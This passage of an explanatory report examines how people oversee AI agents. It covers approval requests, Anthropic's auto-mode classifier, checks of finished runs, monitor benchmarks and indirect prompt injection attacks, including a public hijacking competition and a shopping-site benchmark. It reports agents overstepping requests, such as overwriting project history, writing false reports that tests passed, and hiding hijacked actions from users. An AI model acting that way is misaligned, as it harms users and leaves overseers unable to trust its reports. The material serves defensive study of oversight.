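Habituation within the session also can't explain why testers missed about 83% of the commands early on. Some may not have recognised the danger, and others may already have been in the habit of approving requests in their ordinary work. The testers also had none of their own code to lose in the test environment. People might well be more careful with their own projects, though they would be more absorbed in them too.

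Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, stopping 60% of the unrequested actions when they reviewed everything, although neither group had anything of its own at stake. Yan's participants had few actions to consider, many of them unrequested, and could understand what a lounge pass was without knowing how to program. Anthropic's testers were looking for a single bad command among many ordinary ones. This suggests that people catch more mistakes when requests are few, mistakes are common and the wording is plain, though the studies differ in too many ways to show how much each factor matters. When an agent is usually right, its mistakes are rare, as in Anthropic's test, and so probably harder to catch, but its requests about shopping would be easier to read than commands.

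Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used a model to rate how harmful the actions were and whether the user had explicitly asked for them. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

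The experiment is good evidence that people can approve dangerous commands at a very high rate, even allowing for Anthropic's interest in promoting auto mode. It doesn't show that the second reading is wrong, and both readings are probably true, since people would learn to stop reading requests after a long run of harmless ones.

### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is for the agent to ask only about actions the user can't easily undo, such as paying or emailing the hotel. The formula supports this, because L is small when the user can easily undo an action.

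Software can't always tell how reversible an action is from its type. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents* that a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms something destructive. Clicking "Continue" may open the next page of a booking form on one website and charge the user's card on another.

Yan's experiment partly tests whether people are more careful when they have fewer requests to answer. The people who decided only on flagged actions were no more careful than those who reviewed every action, but they got roughly similar protection for less work. The session may have been too short for the people who reviewed everything to tire.

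Auto mode goes further and answers most requests itself. It lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project, where the developer can review the changes later. Anything riskier goes to a classifier, a model that decides whether the user has authorised the action. The classifier first makes a quick decision, with instructions to "err on the side of blocking". It then reasons at more length only about the actions it flagged.

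Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped, though with so few actions the true miss rate could be noticeably higher or lower. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user had asked Claude to clean up a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

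The engineering post is more cautious than the later announcement. It describes auto mode as a clear improvement for people who had turned off approval requests, but arguably worse for anyone who reviews each action carefully. OpenAI likewise warns that its own version, Auto-review, can make mistakes.

In consumer tasks, a filter like this could learn that publishing someone's passport number is dangerous for almost anyone. It would have much more trouble judging a 6 a.m. departure, which some travellers would consider a bargain and others couldn't use. When a choice depends on taste, the user still has to answer the agent's request or state the preference beforehand.

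Filtering out routine requests may also change how people treat those that remain. A user who sees one request a week might read it carefully, or might assume that the filter has already checked it. Anthropic compared people working alone with the filter working alone, so its experiment can't show which happens. A better test would present a dangerous request both to people using a filter and to people who had been answering every request, then compare how often each group caught it.

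### Asking better questions

Designers can also try to raise d by improving the request itself. xAI suggests telling its agent to show "the current value, proposed value, and expected impact" before it asks to change an advertising budget. A comparable request for the Lisbon flight might be:

> Should I pay $587 for this return flight? It is non-refundable, includes no suitcase and has a nine-hour stop in Newark. A flight with a two-hour stop costs $612, which is over your limit. I left out all morning departures, although you didn't ask me to.

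A traveller can see from this request that the agent applied a filter they didn't want, and that paying another $25 would avoid spending most of a day in Newark. A request that listed only the merchant, item and total would show neither. But the longer request takes more time to read, which raises c, and people who barely glance at a short request may not read a longer one at all.

The information in the request also has to be reliable. The agent that put a medium latte in the cart had stated that it was adding a large one, so a request based on that statement would have been wrong however detailed it was. Facts such as the price and refund terms should come from the shop's page, not from the agent's description. Meta sends the Sentinel's requests directly to the user instead of passing them through the model, which makes it harder for a hijacked agent to change the wording.

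Anthropic found a similar problem with its classifier, which was worse at spotting actions that overstepped when it also read Claude's explanations and the results of Claude's tools. Anthropic removed the explanations partly because Claude might argue that an action was safe when it wasn't. The classifier is a model, but people may be just as easy to persuade, which is a reason to put the evidence first in a request and leave out the agent's arguments.

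A more demanding option is to replace the yes button with a choice. Instead of asking whether to pay $587, the agent would show that fare beside the $612 one and ask which to book, with "neither" as a third answer. The traveller couldn't agree without choosing a particular flight, which would give them a reason to compare the two. Merely making approval slower may not have this effect, because someone can type Yes in a Copilot Studio email, or hold a phone up to their face, without having read anything. Face ID confirms who approved the purchase, which protects against a stranger who picks up the phone, but it doesn't confirm that the user understood what they approved.

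People may learn to pick the first option in a forced choice just as they learned to press yes, and the agent still decides which options to show. A forced choice also makes little sense for a yes-or-no matter such as deleting a folder, where the agent would do better to name the files that can't be recovered. Because forced choices take more effort, designers should probably reserve them for large or irreversible actions on which reasonable people would differ. An experiment could test whether the extra effort catches more mistakes by planting the same bad fare in forced-choice and yes-or-no requests shown to people who had already answered dozens.

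A user's approval covers only what the agent proposes to do next. xAI reminds its users that approval doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done. Approval also doesn't guarantee that a purchase goes through, and OpenAI tells people who approve a Wallet payment to check the merchant's confirmation afterwards.

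## Checking what the agent did

After a run, a user may have four kinds of evidence: the agent's final report, the trace, screenshots, and whatever the agent changed, such as a cart, a sent folder or a bank balance. How useful each is depends largely on how much it relies on the agent's own account. A merchant's confirmation, for example, is worth checking because the agent didn't write it.

### Records the agent wrote and records it didn't

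The table orders evidence from least to most dependent on the agent. It splits the trace in two because software records the agent's actions, while the agent writes the reasons for them.

| Evidence | What produces it | How the agent can still affect it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or card record | The bank | Only by spending money | Which item or size the money bought |
| Order page, cart or sent folder | The shop or email service | By changing or deleting entries it has access to | Options the agent rejected |
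| Screenshots | Software that captures the browser | By choosing which pages to open and how far to scroll | Anything off the screen |
| Log of actions | The software running the agent | By choosing the actions | Whether a click had the intended effect |
| Stated reasons | The agent | By writing them | Influences the agent didn't mention |
| Final report | The agent | By writing it | Most of what happened |

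People who build automatic graders for agents also check more than the agent's own report. *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes training environments for agents, compares a database before and after each task that changes something. A language model then judges whether the difference matches the intended change "and nothing else". A shopper who asked an agent for shoes can similarly check that the cart contains the shoes and no other items. In one *VeriCUA* (2026) case, an agent recorded three clips when the task called for one video, then falsely claimed to have finished. Two other automatic judges passed the run, but a checker that read the device's media store detected the mistake.

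Checking the state of the world doesn't reveal every error. In another *VeriCUA* case, an agent recommended a park in a well-written answer, but a map it had opened 18 steps before the end showed a closer one. *From Review to Reuse* (2026), a study of people reviewing finished runs, describes an agent that read the reviews already in a spreadsheet but didn't use them to filter out old reviews before adding more. The error was hard to see in the finished spreadsheet but easier to see in a diagram of the agent's steps. An agent can also take the right steps and still fail because a website blocks it, which is one reason *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) scores the process and the outcome separately.

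Final reports are the quickest evidence to read and the least complete. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared reports with action logs in 5,115 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. This figure can understate what reports cover, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. A report that the agent had updated twelve files would count as mentioning one of them. Some omissions are also expected, since users want a report that is shorter than the log.

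The unsupported claims are more worrying than the omissions. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions. Part of this pattern is mathematically unavoidable, since a report can't match the plan better than it matches the log of the agent's actions if that log contains every planned step in order. But where agents had strayed furthest, most reports were closer to the abandoned plan than to the log, and the math doesn't guarantee that result. A user who had read the plan beforehand would find such a report familiar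 and reassuring.

### Three Microsoft studies of people checking a trace

In principle, a trace lets the user check the agent's report against what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research that tested how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and shows its plan, a written description of each action and linked screenshots.

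Participants in the first study ran three tasks at once, as a busy user might. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, so the results reflect the person and the agent together. Leaving out attempts that hit technical errors or ran out of time, they got these results:

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to a cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
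| Work out what annual aquarium passes would save a family | 10 of 12 |

In the failed pizza order, the participant had also added garlic puffs and fries. The trace listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held two. Opening the cart would have shown in seconds that one was missing.

The aquarium task had no cart to open. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so these aren't typical failure rates, but the results show that people can miss an important assumption even when the trace is available.

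Several participants found the trace long and repetitive, so the second study tested three summaries of finished runs: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with linked evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Eight of the 12 participants had been in the first study. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. They used each design on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. The checklist also took the longest to use.

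For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and highlighted the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged four runs with the ordinary trace and four with the redesigned interface. Half the answers were wrong in each condition. The counts of caught and accepted answers below are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned interface | Hedges' g |
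|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 | |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 | |
| All judgements correct | 73% | 77% | 0.18 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Average confidence when missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in terms of how much individual results vary:

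g = J × (M₂ − M₁) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the averages with the ordinary and redesigned interfaces, s is the standard deviation of the two sets of results combined, and J is a correction for small samples. For the time taken to catch a wrong answer, (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 is −0.67, and multiplying by a J of about 0.97 gives −0.65. People were faster by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

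These estimates of g are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with no saving. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. Across all judgements, the redesign saved an average of only 12 seconds.

The accuracy result is even weaker than 0.18 suggests. People caught as many wrong answers with the redesigned interface as without it, and the improvement came entirely from their rejecting two fewer right answers. With the redesign, those who missed an error were also more confident that there wasn't one.

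### How a sensible process hides a wrong answer

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they often cited how the agent had reached it. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." People compared the agent's steps with what they would have done themselves, which is a fair way to judge a plan but can miss errors in the result. For example, an agent could visit the aquarium's website, look for each price and multiply correctly, but guess one of the prices. Its work would look the same in outline as if it had found them all.

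People also checked the parts that were easiest to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a quotation matched its screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere. Correct multiplication doesn't show that the youth price is real, but it can make the whole answer seem more trustworthy.

The explanation and the answer also come from the same model. If the model misreads a page, its explanation will probably be consistent with the misreading. The redesigned interface had a similar weakness. The researchers prepared its checklist by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the trace recorded it as met, even if it wasn't, so a green tick could repeat the agent's mistake in a more convincing form. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the extra confidence, though they didn't test this separately.

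A different design produced a similar pattern. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) analysed 96 runs by web agents and found that only about 3 of every 12 steps contained evidence a checker would need. Their tool finds the web pages that support an answer and reopens them live, with the agent's searches and filters applied. Fourteen people used it for four tasks and a standard display with source links for four others.

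With the tool, the average time among people who reached the right answer fell from 168 seconds to 130. When the agent was wrong, people gave the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with the tool and 17 of 28 without it. The overall difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. The researchers told participants to submit correct answers and watched them work, so people checking an agent at home would probably be less careful.

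Live pages are better evidence than a summary. In one example from a tool that shows users the live pages an agent used, a person who sees "Highland Park" in the search box can change it to "Detroit" and get a new result. But the tool chooses which of the agent's pages to show, and some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected.

### Programmers and silent errors

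Long traces are one reason people miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) removed most of that difficulty by giving people short pieces of code. Thirty-six programmers each did six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it contained a silent error, a mistake that produces no visible sign of failure. The instructions included a warning that the check covered only basic functionality.

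One task was to add up charges on gym members' accounts. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, but still passed the check. Someone could catch this by entering a charge and an equal refund, then noticing that the balance wasn't zero.

The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error, compared with 5.8 on the others, but they presumably spent some of that time making the fix.

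Few of the programmers simply skipped checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond the compulsory check, but their efforts failed at different points:

- In 23 tasks, the extra checking stayed general, such as rerunning the example provided or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In 40, they examined a risk specific to the task. Thirty-five of these checks produced evidence that could have exposed the error.
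- In 5 of those 35 tasks, the programmer had the evidence and didn't recognise what it meant. In another 4, they recognised the error but failed to fix it.

The 28 consist of the remaining 26 and two errors that people fixed in other ways. Asking an agent "Did you get everything right?" is equivalent to the general check. Looking for the word "wide" beside a shoe size is much more likely to expose a particular mistake.

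After seeing the results of their first three tasks, the programmers fixed 18 of 35 silent errors in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first, but their confidence hardly changed. They improved mostly because their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, though practice may also have contributed.

Visible failures may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Programmers caught 12 of 24 silent errors in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits the complacency that Parasuraman and others found among users of older automation.

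The group that caught 1 of 11 had only six people, so the result needs a lot of caution. Programmers who met the silent error before the visible failure caught about 39%. If the effect of a failure had just worn off, the later group should have returned to roughly that rate, not dropped to 9%. The paper's overall figures also imply 14 catches after a visible failure, but it reports only 13 across the two groups (12 and 1). The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so one extra catch could matter. Dissanayake and colleagues reasonably call the finding suggestive.

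Some of this probably applies to purchases. An order number shows that the shop accepted the order, but as with a passed check, the result may still be wrong. Users may also be too confident in their checking, since seeing the correct price and date can easily make them feel that they have checked the whole booking.

The rate of missed errors may be quite different for tasks such as shopping or booking travel, though. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent errors and beginners 17%, which suggests that expertise mattered, so people may catch more errors in details they know well, such as their own shoe size. Detection also varied from 1 in 12 for one programming error to 9 in 12 for another, so no single rate applies even to code. On the other hand, errors in a flight booking may be harder to catch, because a traveller can't test the booking the way a programmer can run a function again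 with new inputs. Two-thirds of the tasks in the experiment also contained an error, which gave people more reason to stay alert than a usually reliable agent would.

### Monitors that look for choices the agent never mentioned

To check an agent's work well, people need to know what to look for. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) ask in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* whether software could identify this for them. Their October benchmark, AgentMonBench, tests monitors, which are language models that examine an agent's work. Monitors must find consequential choices that nobody raised with the user and point to the evidence. Each of the benchmark's three parts has 100 examples from software engineering.

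In SpecGAP, the monitor has to spot where a program follows a rule that researchers deleted from its instructions, such as how to score unanswered questions. In SilentSwap, it has to find and explain five changes that researchers made to a program, all of which contradict the documentation but pass the existing tests. In FeedbackTrace, the monitor is shown a real session with a coding agent that stops just before the user objected to something, and it has to identify the decision behind the objection.

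The researchers tried eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. They also tested their own method, which groups and links related evidence before the monitor reads it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the ranges run from the weakest model to the strongest.

| What the monitor had to do | Eight models with the original material | With the evidence grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Identify conditions missing from the instructions (SpecGAP) | 0.12–0.49 | 0.22–0.56 |
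| Explain what had changed (SilentSwap) | 0.13–0.69 | 0.16–0.73 |
| Identify the decision the user objected to (FeedbackTrace) | 0.26–0.51 | 0.28–0.52 |
| Cite at least one correct piece of evidence (FeedbackTrace) | 0.34–0.55 | 0.37–0.61 |

FeedbackTrace comes closest to what a user needs after an agent's run. Grouping the evidence helped most models at most tasks, but the best score for identifying the decision barely changed. Even with grouping, the best monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61 of 100 sessions.

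Every session in that test contained something worth raising with the user. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues gave three models 50 sessions with something worth raising and 50 without. With the grouped evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions it should have, but also 84% of those it shouldn't have. GLM-5.3 was more selective, flagging 54% and 16% respectively.

Even GLM-5.3's rates could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 errands involve a choice the user should hear about. If the monitor's rates on coding tasks held for errands, it would flag 27 of those 50 and 152 of the other 950, so only about 15% of its warnings would be useful. Users would soon learn to ignore such warnings, much as they learn to approve requests without reading them.

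Like the programmers, the monitors often had the evidence but didn't recognise what it meant. In an audit of three models, the relevant evidence was in view in between 69% and 81% of the failures on SpecGAP and SilentSwap, and in every failure on FeedbackTrace.

Monitors may find it easier to check what an agent has claimed than what it has left out, because each claim gives them something specific to look up. Yang and colleagues built a detector for false claims on the newer GPT-6 Astra. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. This result is only loosely comparable with AgentMonBench's, because the model, data and scoring all differ.

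The most encouraging evidence comes from five short case studies where the researchers added their method to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In one, four checks of an online service passed only because the program had reused a stored response. Codex reported that verification had succeeded when it ran without the method, but with the method it said that it hadn't contacted the live service. The researchers ran each case only once with the method and once without, so the cases illustrate what the method can do but don't show how often it works.

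A monitor for consumer errands, like the filters that answer approval requests, would be poor at matters of taste, such as whether to warn the user about a nine-hour layover. It could still report that the agent had excluded every morning flight to Lisbon, which almost any user would find useful.

### Checking one order

For now, users have to do most of the checking themselves. Suppose the agent given the running-shoe instructions reports that it bought a black pair of Brooks Ghosts in size 10 from REI for $131. The user had asked for standard width and set a limit of $140. The check below starts with the record that depends least on the agent. The times are rough estimates for someone already signed in to their accounts.

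1. Look at the card account (30 seconds). It should show one charge, from REI, for no more than $140. This catches a duplicate order, an unfamiliar seller, a total over the limit or a purchase that never went through. Here there is a single charge of exactly $140, which is $9 more than the agent reported.
2. Open the order on REI's website or app without following the agent's link (1 minute). Check the model, size, width, colour, quantity, address and return terms. This catches wrong or extra items. The order includes a $9 pair of socks, and the shoes are wide.
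3. Search the inbox for messages that arrived during the run, then look in the sent folder (1 minute). This can catch a second order, a free trial that will later cost money, or an email the agent sent to the shop. An agent with permission to delete mail could remove these messages, including on an attacker's behalf, so finding nothing is only weak reassurance.
4. Look at the screenshots of the product and checkout pages (1 minute). They may show that the agent chose last year's version of the shoe or left a box ticked that shares the user's data.
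5. Skim the log for the shops the agent visited and the filters it applied (2 to 3 minutes, roughly what Zhang and colleagues' participants needed to check an answer). This catches an incomplete search. If the agent never opened Brooks's own website, it can't have compared the two prices.
6. Read the agent's stated reasons and final report (30 seconds). Comparing them with the other records catches false claims and omissions. The reasons may also explain the socks.

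The user reads the report last so that they aren't already thinking of "size 10" when they open the order and need to notice the word "wide". This precaution is sensible, but none of these experiments tested it.

The full check takes six or seven minutes, which is a long time to spend on a pair of shoes that the user can probably return. The user can find both mistakes in about 90 seconds from the card account and order page, so many people could reasonably stop there. The extra five minutes are easier to justify for a non-refundable flight, and are best spent before the agent pays.

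## Hidden instructions that turn an agent against its user

The wide shoes and extra socks in that order were ordinary mistakes, but an agent can also do the wrong thing because a stranger told it to. In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or email, so that the agent serves the attacker. The attacker only needs to write something where an agent is likely to read it, and doesn't need the user's password or access to their computer.

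### One stream of text

When the user asks for running shoes, the model behind the agent receives a single stream of text containing that request, the company's standing instructions, a record of earlier steps and the text of the open page. Developers label these parts and train models to give the user's words more authority than a web page's. This makes the model less likely to treat a sentence on a page as an order, but nothing in the model itself guarantees that it won't.

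Databases had a similar weakness. Attackers could type a command into a box meant for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers largely solved this by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs a name as a command. This fix is hard to apply to an agent because users want web pages to influence what it does. For example, an agent has to react to a notice that size 10 is sold out, and it should probably follow a shop's instructions for entering a discount code.

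### Why the user may not notice

The user may never see the attacker's text. An agent can read parts of a page that a browser doesn't display, as well as emails and reviews that its user hasn't opened. Someone who has asked an agent to compare 200 reviews is unlikely to search them for instructions aimed at the agent.

A hijacked agent's actions can also look like part of its job. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The hijacked agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. Agents that haven't been hijacked also mark emails as read and leave most of them out, so the summary looks ordinary and the user misses the deadline.

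The final report may not help, because the model that followed the attacker's instructions also writes the report. A trace might show what happened to the contract email, but Dziemian and colleagues argue that traces are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. They didn't test this, but it fits the Microsoft study in which people with an ordinary trace caught only 13 of 24 wrong answers.

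Approval requests have a similar weakness. If an attacker steers the agent towards a particular pair of shoes at $135, the request will correctly show the shop, the shoes and the price, so the user has no obvious reason to refuse.

### A competition to hijack agents unseen

Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week public competition in which people tried to hijack agents without leaving signs that a user would see. Gray Swan, a security company, hosted it with a $40,000 prize pool, and the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded.

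Each scenario gave the agent a harmless task and the attacker a harmful action to make the agent take. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model found that the agent's final answer didn't reveal the attack. Seven scenarios used only the program's check, so successes there didn't have to be concealed.

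Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. But attackers can try more than once. At 0.5%, someone who made 15 independent attempts would have about a 7% chance of succeeding at least once. Over the whole competition, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

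The conditions favoured attackers, who could read the agent's whole conversation with the user before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked for companies' protective filters to be off and, for most models, turned off the extended reasoning that may help a model resist. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single chance to influence the agent. How often a shopper's agent will be hijacked also depends on how often it comes across an attack, which the rates don't measure.

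Agents that took the harmful action didn't always hide it. The published rates imply that the final answer met the test's criteria for concealment in about 24% of such cases for Opus 4.5 and 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across companies, models that were better at resisting attacks weren't consistently worse at concealing them.

Attackers also don't need to know which model a person uses. Of the attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5, 44% to 81% also worked on the other models, depending on the model. One group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A newer model can be much more resistant, though. In the same follow-up, 16% of a collection of successful attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

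### Results for models released in 2026

Anthropic's figures for 2026 show a large improvement, though the tests differ. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers the later models in the table.

| Model | Test | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
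| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, within 200 attempts | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |

The rows for Gray Swan's benchmark are the safest to compare because they use the same test and the same number of attempts. Opus 5's 2.0% is not necessarily worse than the 0.5% that Opus 4.5 scored in the competition, since attackers had 15 attempts against Opus 5 and only one against Opus 4.5. Results also depend on where an agent works. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

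No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a strong result, and it is relevant to shopping agents because they mostly browse. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers also change their methods once they know what fails, and these figures may not hold for the newer models Anthropic has since released.

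In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, prompt injections typed directly into the chat rarely worked, but more succeeded when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An agent that reads email and web pages is exposed mainly to the second kind of attack.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose the agent reports that it ordered the shoes for $131, and nothing in the report looks odd. How much this should reassure the user depends on the chance that a run was hijacked (p), the share of hijacked runs that end in a clean report (h) and the share of honest runs that do (g):

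P(hijacked given a clean report) = ph / (ph + (1 − p)g)

If, for example, p = 0.1%, h = 70% and g = 98%, then 1,000 out of a million errands are hijacked. Of those, 700 end in a clean report, as do about 979,000 honest errands. About 0.07% of the clean reports therefore come from hijacked errands, so reading the report has lowered the risk only from 0.1% to 0.07%.

The report is weak evidence of whether the agent was hijacked, because hijacked and honest runs often produce the same report. If both were equally likely to end in a clean report, the user would learn nothing about hijacking from reading one. The competition gives a rough idea of realistic values for h, and the table leaves p and g unchanged.

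| Hijacked runs with a clean report (h) | Where the value comes from | Risk after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | Opus 4.5 in the competition | 0.025% |
| 53% | Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition | 0.054% |
| 70% | Illustration | 0.071% |
| 98% | Same as honest runs | 0.1% |

A check that doesn't depend on the agent can do much better. Suppose that checking the card account misses only 5% of hijackings and never raises a false alarm. Then 50 of the 1,000 hijacked runs go undetected, which leaves a risk of about 0.005%. A clean report lowers the risk only a little further, to about 0.0036%, provided that the hijackings the check misses are no more likely than others to have clean reports.

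The 5% is also invented, and no single check is that good for every kind of attack. A card account can show a payment to a stranger, but not that the agent sent someone a passport number, which might appear in the sent folder. So the user needs to choose which records to check based on which accounts the agent could use.

A report that does contain something odd is more informative. With the original figures, the chance that the run was hijacked rises from 0.1% to about 1.5%, but more than 98% of odd reports would still come from runs with no attacker.

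A serious limitation of the competition's values of h is that a language model judged whether each answer was clean, and no human users took part. A person who knew that a contract deadline was coming might wonder why the summary didn't mention it, while someone in a hurry might miss an explicit mention of the attack. The closest evidence on human users comes from people who supervised Operator on manipulative websites, and from Anthropic's testers, only 13.6% of whom refused a planted dangerous command. Neither experiment asked people to recognise that an agent was working for somebody else.

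A direct test would show people a mix of hijacked runs, runs with ordinary mistakes and clean runs, and ask which ones they would act on. Some could see only the final report, while others could also open the order page and the sent folder. The results would give values for h and the 5% based on what people notice.

### Who bears the harm

An attack on an agent can hurt people other than its user. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built StakeBench, a benchmark set in a replica of an online shop, to measure how attacks harm users, sellers and the shopping platform. They tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across 1,872 runs in which the agent encountered hostile content in the shop, 42% to 69% of attacks succeeded, depending on the agent and model.

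| Target | Examples of harm | Attack succeeded | Attack disrupted the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Unwanted purchase, altered order, leaked personal details | About 50% | About 19% |
| Seller | Distorted reviews or ratings, cancelled or inflated orders | 57–60% | 35–39% |

Attacks on users succeeded in about half the runs but disrupted the task in only about 19%. So at least 31% of runs harmed the user without disrupting the original task, even if every disrupted run was also a successful attack. A user who checks only whether the agent did what they asked would miss all of these attacks, which make up more than three-fifths of the successful attacks on users.

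Attacks also succeeded more often when the result was harder to spot. When the attacker's product was in the same category as the one the user wanted, attacks succeeded in 71% of runs with BrowserUse and 79% with NanoBrowser, compared with 31% and 28% when it was in a different category. A shopper who asked for running shoes would know something was wrong if they received a blender, but might not suspect an attack if they received a different pair of running shoes.

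Users can't easily detect harm to sellers. A person whose agent leaves an unfair rating may never look at it, even though it could appear under their name. The harm to platforms is partly a matter of definition, because Wang and colleagues counted each of these attacks on a user or seller as also harming the platform, for example by getting around its permissions.

These success rates are much higher than those in the competition because the studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues repeated attacks they had selected after pilot runs, while the competition's figures include every failed experiment by hundreds of participants. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack also had to stay concealed to count as a success. Neither set of rates applies directly to Muse or Dots.

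StakeBench shows that an agent's safety depends on more than how well its model resists attacks, so users can't judge that safety just by knowing which model the agent runs on. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the attack success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse.

More capable agents may also run into more attacks. In one comparison, attacks on BrowserUse succeeded in 71% of runs when the agent had to complete the whole shopping task, and in 97% when it started at the hostile content. In the full task, the agent apparently often got lost before it reached the attack. An agent that navigates better would reach the attack more often, though a newer model may also be better at resisting it.

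### Whether a filter can solve the problem

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that a filter that checks pages and emails before the agent acts on them can't determine from the text alone whether they contain an attack. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and mention that the head of department has approved it. The agent should take the approval into account if it is real, but the same words are an attack if it isn't.

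Whether an action is legitimate also depends on what the user delegated. An agent allowed to answer routine emails can reasonably confirm that a contract has arrived. If the user asked only for a summary, sending the same confirmation would exceed the request. A filter that checks the email without access to the user's request can't tell these cases apart.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian support the argument with a short proof. They consider two situations that look identical to the agent, even after it has checked everything it can. In one the action is appropriate, and in the other an attacker has made it look appropriate. Since the agent has the same information in both, it must act with the same probability, q. It therefore carries out the attack with probability q and wrongly refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − q. The two error rates add up to 100%, so making the agent more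 cautious prevents more attacks but blocks equally more legitimate requests.

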